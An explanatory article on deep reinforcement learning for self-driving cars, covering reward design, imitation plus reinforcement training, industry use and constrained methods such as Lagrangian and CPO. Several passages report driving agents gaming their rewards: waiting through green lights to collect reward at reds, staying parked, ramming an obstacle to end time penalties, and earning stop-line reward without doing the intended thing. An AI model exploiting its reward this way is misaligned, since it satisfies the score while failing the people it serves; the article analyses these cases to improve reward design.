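# Deep reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles: avoiding damage and reaching the destination

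## How a reinforcement learning agent learns to drive

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In an autonomous vehicle, the network turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking commands, or into a planned path for the next few seconds. Training happens mostly in simulators because an untrained network crashes often.

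A self-driving vehicle should both attain its objective and avoid damage. Objective attainment is how far the agent achieves its task, such as reaching the destination on time. Damage avoidance means preventing or reducing harm to people, vehicles and property. A parked car avoids almost all damage but never reaches its destination, so the agent has to take some risk to get there. How much risk it takes depends heavily on how its designers define the reward.

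### A 10 km trip as a learning problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that chooses actions, receives a new observation from the environment after each one, and aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards. A 10 km trip across town can illustrate these terms.

The state of a trip at any moment includes the car's position and speed, the other road users, and the colour of the next traffic light. The car senses only part of this state. For example, a camera cannot see behind a lorry. An action is what the car does next. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the car senses into an action or a planned path. A learned controller is a driving policy whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

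The reward function scores each step. For this trip, it gives a total of 1 for reaching the destination, spread evenly along the route at 0.1 per kilometre. A crash ends the trip and adds a collision penalty of −C, where C is a positive number that the designer chooses. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole drive. A trip without a crash returns 1, a drive that ends in a crash after 6 km returns 0.6 − C, and staying parked returns 0. Because traffic is partly random, the same policy will produce different returns on different days, so training aims to maximize the average return.

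Most algorithms also discount. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step that separates it from the present:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the discount factor γ as setting the present value of future rewards. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) set γ at 0.92. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for 43% of its full amount, and the penalty for a crash fifty steps away counts for under 2%. If the car received its +1 only on arrival, it would get practically no signal from that reward while still thousands of steps away, which is one reason to reward progress along the way. The 10 km example leaves out discounting (γ = 1), so its return is the plain sum of the rewards.

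Many driving studies use an actor-critic method to adjust the policy based on rewards. This method trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the return still to come from the current state. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the critic's prediction for the new state, then subtracts the prediction for the previous state. Suppose the critic's prediction is 0.5, then drops to 0.3 when the car pulls out around a parked van and meets an oncoming bus. If the reward for that step is close to zero, the difference is about −0.2, so the algorithm makes pulling out in that situation slightly less likely. Over millions of steps, these small adjustments shape how the car drives.

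*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% of them use model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how the world responds. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

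### Imitation first, then reinforcement

A network that starts from random behaviour needs an enormous number of trials to learn even basic skills such as staying in a lane, so developers usually begin with imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the driver's actions from what the driver saw. Recordings are plentiful, developers do not need to design a reward, and the trained policy drives more or less like a person.

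A policy cloned from an expert's driving tends to drift, though. Kieto (2026) explains in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that cloning trains the policy on the situations the expert got into, but on the road each of the policy's actions affects what it senses next. A small steering error puts the car somewhere no human driver was. The network has few examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Drift is not inevitable, since Kieto's own small network drove for hours in CARLA after cloning alone. However, there was no other traffic, and Kieto classes the result as an observation rather than a measurement.

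The other weakness is that human logs contain few crashes. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that pure imitation could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They had to perturb the recorded drives to produce collisions and off-road driving, then penalise both in training. A cloned policy's training loss measures distance from the human's behaviour and does not explicitly penalise contact, and a path that clips a parked car may be only centimetres from one that clears it.

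Developers add a stage of reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, where the policy's actions change what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, compares the alternative, replaying recorded data, to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed loop, the policy can drift off course, get into dangerous situations and be penalized for them, as often as the available computing power allows.

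In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research (2026) first trained a model by imitation, on about 3.1 million samples, to turn camera images and navigation instructions into a planned path and speed. They then froze most of the model and used reinforcement learning to train a policy that corrects the plan. The reward at each step was progress along the route, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults, minus a hard penalty for events such as colliding or running a red light, which also ended the drive. Training took about six days, using 64 simulators in parallel and 100 million samples.

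On 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 staged hazards, the imitation-only model completed none successfully. After reinforcement learning it completed 25%, and the average share of the route covered rose from 21% to 47%. The gain is large, but a 25% completion rate is still too low for practical use. The gain nearly disappears on a benchmark of routes averaging 150 metres. There, a version of the model built on the same base as an earlier imitation-only system succeeded on 68.2% of routes, compared with 67.3% for that system, but scored lower on emergency braking (83.4% against 88.3%). This may be partly because drift has little time to build up in 150 metres.

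The second stage can also take little training. In *MAGNIFIED*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 1.25% as much training for reinforcement as for imitation, with a reward that penalised only overlapping another road user and leaving the road. The share of planned paths that overlapped another road user fell from 10.1% to 9.0%, and the share that left the road fell from 5.6% to 3.4%. They scored the plans against recorded scenes, in which other road users don't react to the car, so these figures are weaker evidence about driving than closed-loop results would be.

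Lu and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning in a single objective instead of running one after the other. Their comparison is the most useful for seeing what each contributes. They used data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A failure is a ten-second scene in which the car collides or leaves the road. The figures below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

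| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination did best by a clear margin in dangerous scenes, but closed-loop imitation was slightly ahead over all scenes. The reward covered only collisions and road edges, not progress, and the policies trained on it travelled less far, as the last column shows. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got noticeably further without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made performance worse.

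Some researchers train agents without recordings of human driving. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes agents that learned entirely by driving among copies of themselves in simulated towns, following a method that Apple researchers published as GIGAFLOW. It reports results close to the best on standard planning benchmarks, though only in simulation. Training by imitation first and then by reinforcement is still more common.

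### Reinforcement learning in vehicles on the road

Companies now say they use reinforcement learning in two categories of vehicles that the public rides in. A driver assistance system (Level 2 for the kind Tesla sells) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system (Level 4 for a driverless taxi) performs the whole driving task under stated conditions without human supervision. If the policy makes a mistake in a vehicle with driver assistance, the human may still catch it.

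Waymo operates in the second category. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three components built on one underlying model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic that responds to the car, and the Critic evaluates the driving on criteria including safety, compliance with traffic law and how smoothly the car turns. This Critic is a much larger system than the critic network in an actor-critic algorithm, which only predicts returns. Reinforcement learning takes place in what Waymo calls its inner learning loop, where the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In an outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in logs of real journeys, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator and Critic test the result. Waymo releases it only after applying its safety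 framework and finding no unreasonable risk.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes a generative model that has since expanded the range of scenarios in the Simulator. It can produce scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as tornadoes and stray elephants. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the model. Its two posts on its AI also do not give the reward function, so outsiders cannot tell how the company weighs a collision against a delay.

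Tesla offers even less evidence, only a few lines in release notes. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) reproduces the notes of 15 June 2026 for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14.3.4, which list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the training of the driving network. Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to harder training examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety", and better handling of traffic lights to difficult cases drawn from the fleet. It also warns that the software "does not make your vehicle autonomous". Version 15 began reaching customers in November 2026. In its notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla attributes the main safety gain to an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. The driver must still watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD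 v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

Cars that run the same software can fall into different categories. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports that Tesla's head of AI said the company's robotaxis and its customers' cars would run the same software, but that customers' cars would have to join Tesla's fleet management and stay within its geofenced areas to drive without a person.

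As far as the companies say, all this training takes place before release. Cars on the road supply recordings, engineers use them to train a new version elsewhere, and the fleet receives it as an update. Neither company describes cars trying out actions in live traffic to learn which ones earn a reward.

### Waiting and going at a left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car turns across oncoming traffic at a green light with no arrow to hold that traffic back. If the car misjudges the gap, an oncoming vehicle hits it in the side, but waiting delays the passenger and causes a queue to build up behind.

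Waiting can also cause damage. In one scene from Lu and colleagues, a car driven by the policy trained with reinforcement learning alone slows down inside an intersection, and the car behind runs into it. The other cars in the simulation followed their recorded paths and could not brake in response, so the scene exaggerates the danger, but real drivers also get hit from behind when they hesitate where others expect them to move.

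The reward for the 10 km trip barely reflects the harm of waiting too long at a junction. A car that waits there for ten minutes and then completes the trip still receives a reward of 1, so only pulling out can lower its reward. A discount factor below 1 or a small penalty for every second would discourage delay. Waiting also delays the people in the queue, but the policy learns to account for this only if the designers include it in training.

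Designers can build in damage avoidance in broadly three ways, and a single vehicle can combine them. The first is to include a penalty for damage in the reward, where it is weighed against progress. The second is to impose a constraint, so that training maximises reward while keeping a separate measure, such as the expected crash rate, below a limit. The third is to add a safety layer outside the policy that checks each proposed action and can replace it. Waymo's onboard validation layer, which checks the Driver's planned paths, is an example.

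## The view that damage can be priced inside the reward

Every car journey carries some risk of a crash, which people accept because they want to get somewhere. A town that sets its speed limit at 50 km/h instead of 10 km/h accepts more risk for everyone on its streets in exchange for faster travel. The argument for including damage in the reward is that the designers of a learned controller should make this tradeoff openly. They assign progress, delay, discomfort and damage values on a single scale, then train a policy to maximize the average total.

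In the left-turn example, suppose the car is halfway through its 10 km trip, with 0.5 of reward still to earn, and the reward function subtracts 0.002 for every second of delay. Waiting 20 seconds for a large gap loses 0.04. Pulling out now adds a one in a thousand chance of a crash, which would subtract the collision penalty C and forfeit the remaining 0.5. The expected loss from that risk is about 0.02 if C is 20, so pulling out scores better, and about 0.10 if C is 100, so waiting does. The two choices tie at C = 39.5. Human drivers make the same decision many times a day without putting a figure on it, whereas anyone who can see the reward function can work out which risks it makes worthwhile, and object.

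Including damage in the reward also leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the training algorithm. Planners with hand-written rules work well in ordinary traffic, but Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that harder situations need special rules, and that writing them is unlikely to scale to all the rare situations on real roads. The strongest rule-based planner in their CARLA tests, PDM-Lite, reads from the simulator which staged hazard is coming and applies a rule for it, but a car on a real road would not have that information. A reward function specifies only which outcomes are good or bad, so in principle the same few numbers also cover situations that no engineer thought of.

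### Adding up the terms

Most driving rewards are weighted sums:

reward = k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + k₃r₃ + …

Each r scores one aspect of the driving, and each k is a weight that the designer chooses. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi, uses this form with six terms.

| Term | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance moved forward, capped at 5 and divided by 5, so at most 1 |
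| Drivable area | Depends on how many of the car's four corners are on the drivable surface |
| Time to collision | 0 at 3 seconds or more, falling steadily to −1 at 1.5 seconds or less |
| Collision | −1 if the car overlaps another object |
| Off-road | −1 if the car leaves the road severely |
| Comfort | A penalty for exceeding limits on speed, acceleration, turning rate and jerk |

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Xiaomi does not give the weights, and the trade-off between collisions and progress depends on them. If all six weights were equal, the penalty for a collision would exactly cancel the reward for one step of maximum progress.

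Badly chosen weights can make crashing the best option. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) retell an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the car's path. A human driver would wait. But if the reward function subtracts 0.01 for every step without progress and 5 for a crash, an agent that expects to wait more than 500 steps does better by driving into the obstacle, because the crash ends the drive and stops the penalties. Without discounting, a larger collision penalty only increases how long the expected wait must be before crashing is the better option.

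A reward that sums several terms can also contain loopholes, and Jaeger and colleagues found one in the reward of Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning agent for CARLA. Roach's car is rewarded for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for a short one, so some policies learned to wait through the green and collect more reward at the next red. Many of them later stopped doing this, but even the final policies slowed down as they approached green lights.

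The same reward failed when Jaeger and colleagues trained with larger batches. A batch is the set of driving samples that a training algorithm averages before each adjustment to the network, and larger ones let engineers spread the work over many simulators. Raising the batch size from 256 samples to 1,024 cut the driving score under Roach's reward from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the agent settled into not driving, since a parked car earns reward for its position and direction.

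### Multiplying progress by penalty factors

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward:

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this step, so the total reward for a drive is at most 100. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 for a minor fault, and equals 1 when the car isn't committing that fault. A factor of 0.5 for speeding, for example, would halve the reward for every metre driven too fast. A collision or another major fault ends the drive. T is the extra penalty for that fault, which is 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 for everything else.

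This design gives a car no reward for standing still, which removes the loophole at the traffic light. The reward also contains no target speed or position, so the agent can find its own way of driving. The new reward improved from 21 to 38 at the batch size that ruined Roach's reward.

The penalty for a crash is less obvious than in a weighted sum because most of it is lost progress. On the 10 km trip, a car that crashes after 6 km gets 60 − 1 = 59 points, so it loses 41. A crash in the last 100 metres loses only 2 points, even if the people in the other car are hurt just as badly. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained agent, which crashes constantly, doesn't learn never to set off. Only a faultless drive earns the full 100 points, but no policy in their tests drives faultlessly, so the scores for imperfect drives matter too.

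The CaRL agent trained on 300 million samples and was tested on the same 36 CARLA routes that Shi and colleagues later used for their camera-based model. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each fault.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
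| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

CaRL performs far better than the other two reinforcement learning agents, so reward design and the amount of training matter. It still hits other vehicles twice as often as PDM-Lite, but PDM-Lite drives more slowly (12.5 km/h on average, against CaRL's 16.4 km/h) and has the advance notice described above. On nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic scenes, CaRL scored 90.6 out of 100 when the other cars reacted to it, compared with 92.1 for the best rule-based planner and 82.7 for the best earlier learned planner.

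All these tests ran in simulators that gave the planners exact information about their surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for future work.

### Charging more for worse crashes

CaRL charges the same for scraping a parked van as for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues criticises fixed penalties for this reason and describes several alternatives. Some designers set a higher penalty for some types of road user than for others. Some use the damage that the simulator calculates, although damage is very hard to calculate for a real crash. Others use the car's speed v at the moment of impact:

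penalty = −x × (v² + 0.5)

The designer chooses the constant x. With v in metres per second, the penalty is 25.5x for a crash at 5 m/s and 100.5x for a crash at 10 m/s. Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the penalty, much as it quadruples the energy of the impact.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a gentler version:

penalty = −(0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max)

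This penalty is −0.5 for a stationary car and −1 for a car at its top speed. Unlike a fixed penalty, either version gives the agent a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. But this gentler version penalises a crash at top speed only a third more than a crash at half that speed. And v is the car's own speed, so a car that stops in front of a lorry and is hit receives the minimum penalty, however fast the lorry is travelling.

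### Charging for near misses

A penalty that applies only at impact is the same whether the car misses a cyclist by ten centimetres or by two metres. It also gives the agent no warning in the seconds before a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore add a risk penalty at every step.

1. Measure the distance to the other road user along the road (dx) and across it (dy). From each, subtract the distance at which the two vehicles would touch (cx and cy), which is half their combined length or width.

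2. Set the clearances that the car should keep (rx and ry). One pair is fixed, at 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it. A second pair depends on speed and adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of worst-case formulas for safe distances. Behind another car, it assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the agent's car first accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes only moderately. If both cars are travelling at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), the clearance comes to 7.4 m. For a stationary obstacle it is 9.7 m.

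3. Turn each pair of clearances into a charge between 0 and 1:

   charge = [((dx − cx) / rx)^a + ((dy − cy) / ry)^b + 1]^−4

The exponents a and b are 4 for the direction that matters more and 2 for the other. If we consider only the gap along the road behind another car, the penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and almost zero at twice the clearance.

4. For crossing traffic, replace the speed-dependent charge with one based on time to collision, assuming that both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. The charge is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

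5. Average the fixed and the speed-dependent charge, and apply the result for the most dangerous road user nearby.

The reward for progress at top speed is 1 per step, and the risk penalty has the same weight. A car that follows another at 6 m/s and keeps the full 7.4 m distance receives a penalty of about 0.03 per step. At half that distance the penalty is 0.39, more than a third of the car's reward for moving. Driving style has a weight of 0.25 and comfort about 0.06. The agent receives no penalty for running out of time, which removes the reason to ram an obstacle instead of waiting.

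The team tested the reward in CARLA at three junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. They compared three agents, each with more reward terms than the last. Each cell gives the result at half the maximum traffic density, then at full density.

| Terms in the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 34.2% / 21.2% | 42.5% / 61.9% | 23.2% / 16.7% |
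| The same, plus driving style and comfort | 64.0% / 36.3% | 35.5% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| The same, plus the risk charge | 73.1% / 48.4% | 19.6% / 38.8% | 7.3% / 12.8% |

The risk charge lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two fifths, across these two densities and a third density between them. The car also reached its goal more often, at almost the same speed. However, agents with the risk charge left the road far more often, and counting both kinds of failure reduces the improvement at full density from 24 points to 11. Abouelazm and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off. An agent that collides in 39% of attempts at under 22 km/h is still far from fit for a road.

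### Priced rewards at larger scale

The most ambitious test of penalizing damage through the reward is GIGAFLOW, Apple's self-play method, which uses no human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) reports that after training over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, also in simulation. *SHRED* (2026) points out that one policy controls the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and all of them move according to the same vehicle model. Real pedestrians can stop suddenly or step sideways, so the long interval between incidents may not hold on streets with many pedestrians.

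*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes self-play policies built on GIGAFLOW's ideas by a team that hopes to deploy one in the Estonian city of Tartu. In the team's own test scenarios, the policies crossed junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and earned reward at the stop lines of traffic lights without doing what the designers intended. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, a habit that is easy to pick up in self-play because every other driver is a copy of the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a similar concern that policies trained this way may diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

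The Tartu policies also used reward conditioning, in which the network receives the settings of its reward as an input. One network can then learn many driving styles, from hurried to cautious. This is a practical advantage of including damage in the reward, because designers could raise the penalty for risk in a school district, for example, without retraining the policy.

Combining a reward that penalizes damage with human driving data avoids some of these problems. The 2022 Waymo study by Lu and colleagues was an early large-scale example, also in simulation.

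In a more recent experiment, from November 2026, Xiaomi took an existing driving model that plans directly from camera images and trained it further with the six-term reward, inside a simulator that generates video of what the car would see next. The resulting policy collided in 0.4% of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% and 1.4% for two leading models without this training. It made about as much progress as the better of the two (84.5% against 84.7%), so it didn't avoid collisions by driving timidly. In one scene with a stopped vehicle ahead, it went around, while the comparison model waited behind the vehicle and was hit from the rear.

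These figures amount to 4 collisions, compared with 12 and 14, so the true size of the gain is uncertain. Xiaomi also tested the policy in the same kind of generated world it had trained in, which probably makes it look better than it is. Some evidence suggests that this world resembles the road. When the team compared six versions of its driving software on dangerous lane changes and late braking, the simulator ranked them in the same order as tests with real vehicles. But *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports no road test of the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

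### Whose harm counts when a crash is unavoidable

Sometimes every available action ends in a crash. A rule that only forbids collisions can't help the agent choose between them, because they all break it. A reward that penalizes each crash according to the damage it does still ranks the actions, so the agent can choose the least harmful.

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, study this with three heavy vehicles driving in a line. The first makes an emergency stop. The second starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds, and the third brakes as hard as it can after 0.8 seconds. The second can brake harder than the third, so if it brakes fully, it may avoid hitting the first but be hit by the third. The vehicles exchange their positions, speeds and braking capacities by radio, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the second vehicle's braking.

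When two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ collide at a closing speed u, the harm to each is

harm to vehicle 1 = u² × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

harm to vehicle 2 = u² × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

The harm is greater for the lighter vehicle, as in real crashes. If a 1-tonne car and a 3-tonne van collide at 5 m/s, the harm is 18.75 to the car and 6.25 to the van. The study adds up the harm to all three vehicles and trains the middle one to keep the total low. The reward also includes penalties for near misses and jerky braking, and a bonus for stopping without a collision.

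In 10,000 simulated emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 65 to 79 km/h, full braking by the middle vehicle led to a collision 94% of the time and an average harm of 33.6. An earlier method, which calculates the best constant braking force, reduced these to 85% and 9.9. A system that combined this method with reinforcement learning reduced them to about 59% and 5.7. Before each emergency stop, it predicted the harm from both methods and used the learned policy only if its predicted harm was no higher than that of the calculated braking force.

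That check proved useful when the team deliberately used an undertrained policy. On its own, the policy crashed less often than the calculated method (75% versus 85%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 versus 9.9) because its crashes were worse. A reward that counted only collisions would have given the undertrained policy the higher score.

The policies also included manoeuvres that few engineers would write into a rule. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead was only 5 metres away but moving faster, and the vehicle behind was closing in. One policy accelerated briefly before braking fully, which kept more distance from the vehicle behind.

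One objection is that adding up harm this way is a moral choice, even though it looks like physics. When the two harms in a collision are added, the masses cancel and the total is u², so it doesn't depend on which vehicle is harmed more or how many people are on board. Squaring the speed makes one collision at 10 m/s count as much as four at 5 m/s, so the policy can score better by spreading the harm over more people. The reward also has separate weights for the collision in front and the collision behind, and changing either weight shifts harm from one group of people to another.

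Wang and colleagues answer this objection only implicitly, through how they frame the problem. They describe minimising total harm as ethical and call full braking by the middle vehicle "non-ethical" because it ignores the vehicle behind. They do not explain why they chose total harm over other measures, such as the harm to whoever is hurt most.

A better reply for them is that full braking also distributes harm, because it gives zero weight to the people behind. Every way of braking favours someone, and when the weight is written down, other people can at least see whom it favours and argue for a different one.

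This reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle who should choose the weights. A passenger might reasonably object to a car that accelerates towards the vehicle ahead to protect a driver who was following too closely, and the formula has no term for fault. Legislators could set the weights, or at least require companies to publish them, which would answer much of the complaint. Someone who thinks that no amount of saved time justifies additional injuries would still object to any finite weight on damage, and would want a constraint on the crash rate instead.

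## The view that damage avoidance must be a constraint

With a collision penalty of 100, the car in the left-turn example waits 20 seconds for a large gap, but if the wait would exceed about 50 seconds, pulling out without waiting for it gets a higher score. A heavier penalty only raises that threshold. If faster arrival should never justify extra crashes, a penalty that a long enough delay can outweigh is the wrong kind of rule. On this view, a vehicle's permitted crash rate shouldn't depend on the length of the queue, just as the legal alcohol limit doesn't rise for drivers who are late.

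People who hold this view remove harm from the reward and limit it separately. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that for many tasks, such as robots working around people, it can be easier to specify a reward and a constraint than to produce safe behaviour through the reward alone. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reward shaping is insufficient because it gives no formal guarantee against catastrophic outcomes. Whether a constraint provides such a guarantee depends on what it limits.

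### Separate totals for reward and cost

The states, actions and rewards of the 10 km trip, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, form a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function, which scores harm at each step, and a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. A problem can have several costs, such as one for crashes and one for drifting out of the lane, each with its own limit.

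On the 10 km trip, the reward would cover only progress, and a crash would end the drive and incur a cost of 1. J_C is then the probability of a crash per drive. A limit of d = 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred drives, which is far too many for a real car but makes the arithmetic easy. If each hasty left turn carries a one in a thousand risk of a crash, the car can make about ten per trip. An eleventh would exceed the limit, no matter how much time it saved.

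### The Lagrangian method

Training a neural network means pushing one score upwards, and a limit isn't a score. The Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, combines the two in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. In a simple version, each round has three steps.

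1. Drive a batch of trips with the current policy, and record the rewards and costs.

2. Update the policy in the usual way, but use reward − λ × cost as the score for each step.

3. Update the multiplier with the rule

   new λ = max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

   where η (eta) sets how fast it moves.

Suppose λ is 2, d is 0.01 and η is 10, and 5 of every 100 drives in the batch end in a crash. This crash rate of 0.05 exceeds the limit by 0.04, so λ rises by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 to 2.4. In the next round, every crash subtracts 2.4 instead of 2, which pushes the policy harder toward avoiding crashes. If the crash rate later drops to 0.005, λ falls by 0.05. λ stops changing when the crash rate equals d, or when λ reaches zero because the policy stays under the limit without any penalty.

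If the multiplier λ started at zero and rose by 0.4 per round, it would need about a hundred rounds to reach 39.5, the penalty at which waiting and going are equally good for the car in the left-turn example. Until then, the policy would train with too small a penalty.

Achiam and colleagues saw the same lag in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. The robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round, when its cost rose sharply and λ did not increase fast enough to keep up. In simpler tasks they tried starting λ at 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could sharply reduce its return.

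The method doesn't depend on the size of the network. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model with three billion parameters that writes planned paths as text. The reinforcement stage used about 11,000 driving scenes.

### Constrained policy optimisation and its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the policy close to the cost limit d throughout training. From the policies similar to the current one, each update selects the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is at most d. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update instead of carrying the old one forward. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update aims only to reduce cost.

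They prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

δ (delta) is the largest permitted difference between the old and new policies, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. ε (epsilon) measures how much the new policy's choice of action could change the expected future cost in the state where that change is largest.

For a driving task, this bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 14, even though the total cost of a drive that ends at the first crash is at most 1. The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, but the practical version approximates the solution and estimates costs from samples. The bound applies to the average cost in the training environment, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single drive or about traffic that the simulator lacks.

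In practice, CPO did much better than the bound. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in two of the simpler tasks, and it generally enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method during training. Achiam and colleagues also tested fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The tasks involved running and collecting rather than driving, but the results show how narrow the range of workable penalties can be.

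### Average harm, crash probability and the worst cases

A limit can apply to different features of the same record. Suppose two policies each drive 1,000 trips.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10, each with a harm of 1 | 1, with a harm of 10 |
| Average harm per drive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a crash | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of drives | 1 | 10 |

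A limit on average harm can't separate a policy that scrapes ten parked cars from one that badly injures a cyclist. A chance constraint limits the probability of a crash, so a limit of 0.5% would rule out the first policy and accept the second. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) would do the reverse, because it bounds the expected loss in a chosen share of the worst scenarios, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. If every crash counts as 1, regardless of severity, limiting the average is the same as limiting the probability.

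Tail limits suit a task in which rare events cause most of the damage, but the tail is hard to estimate because even 1,000 drives include only one in the worst 0.1%.

Treating damage avoidance as an objective can also make an agent too timid. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained an agent to maximise the average of the worst quarter of its returns, rather than to keep that average above a limit. The agent treated ordinary traffic as highly dangerous and froze when they narrowed the share too far, but it committed more violations when they counted all returns equally.

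### Safety rules that outrank progress

Under all these limits, the car can still accept more harm to go faster, until it reaches the limit. A strict priority ordering prevents this by ranking the objectives, so progress matters only when two options tie on every safety rule above it.

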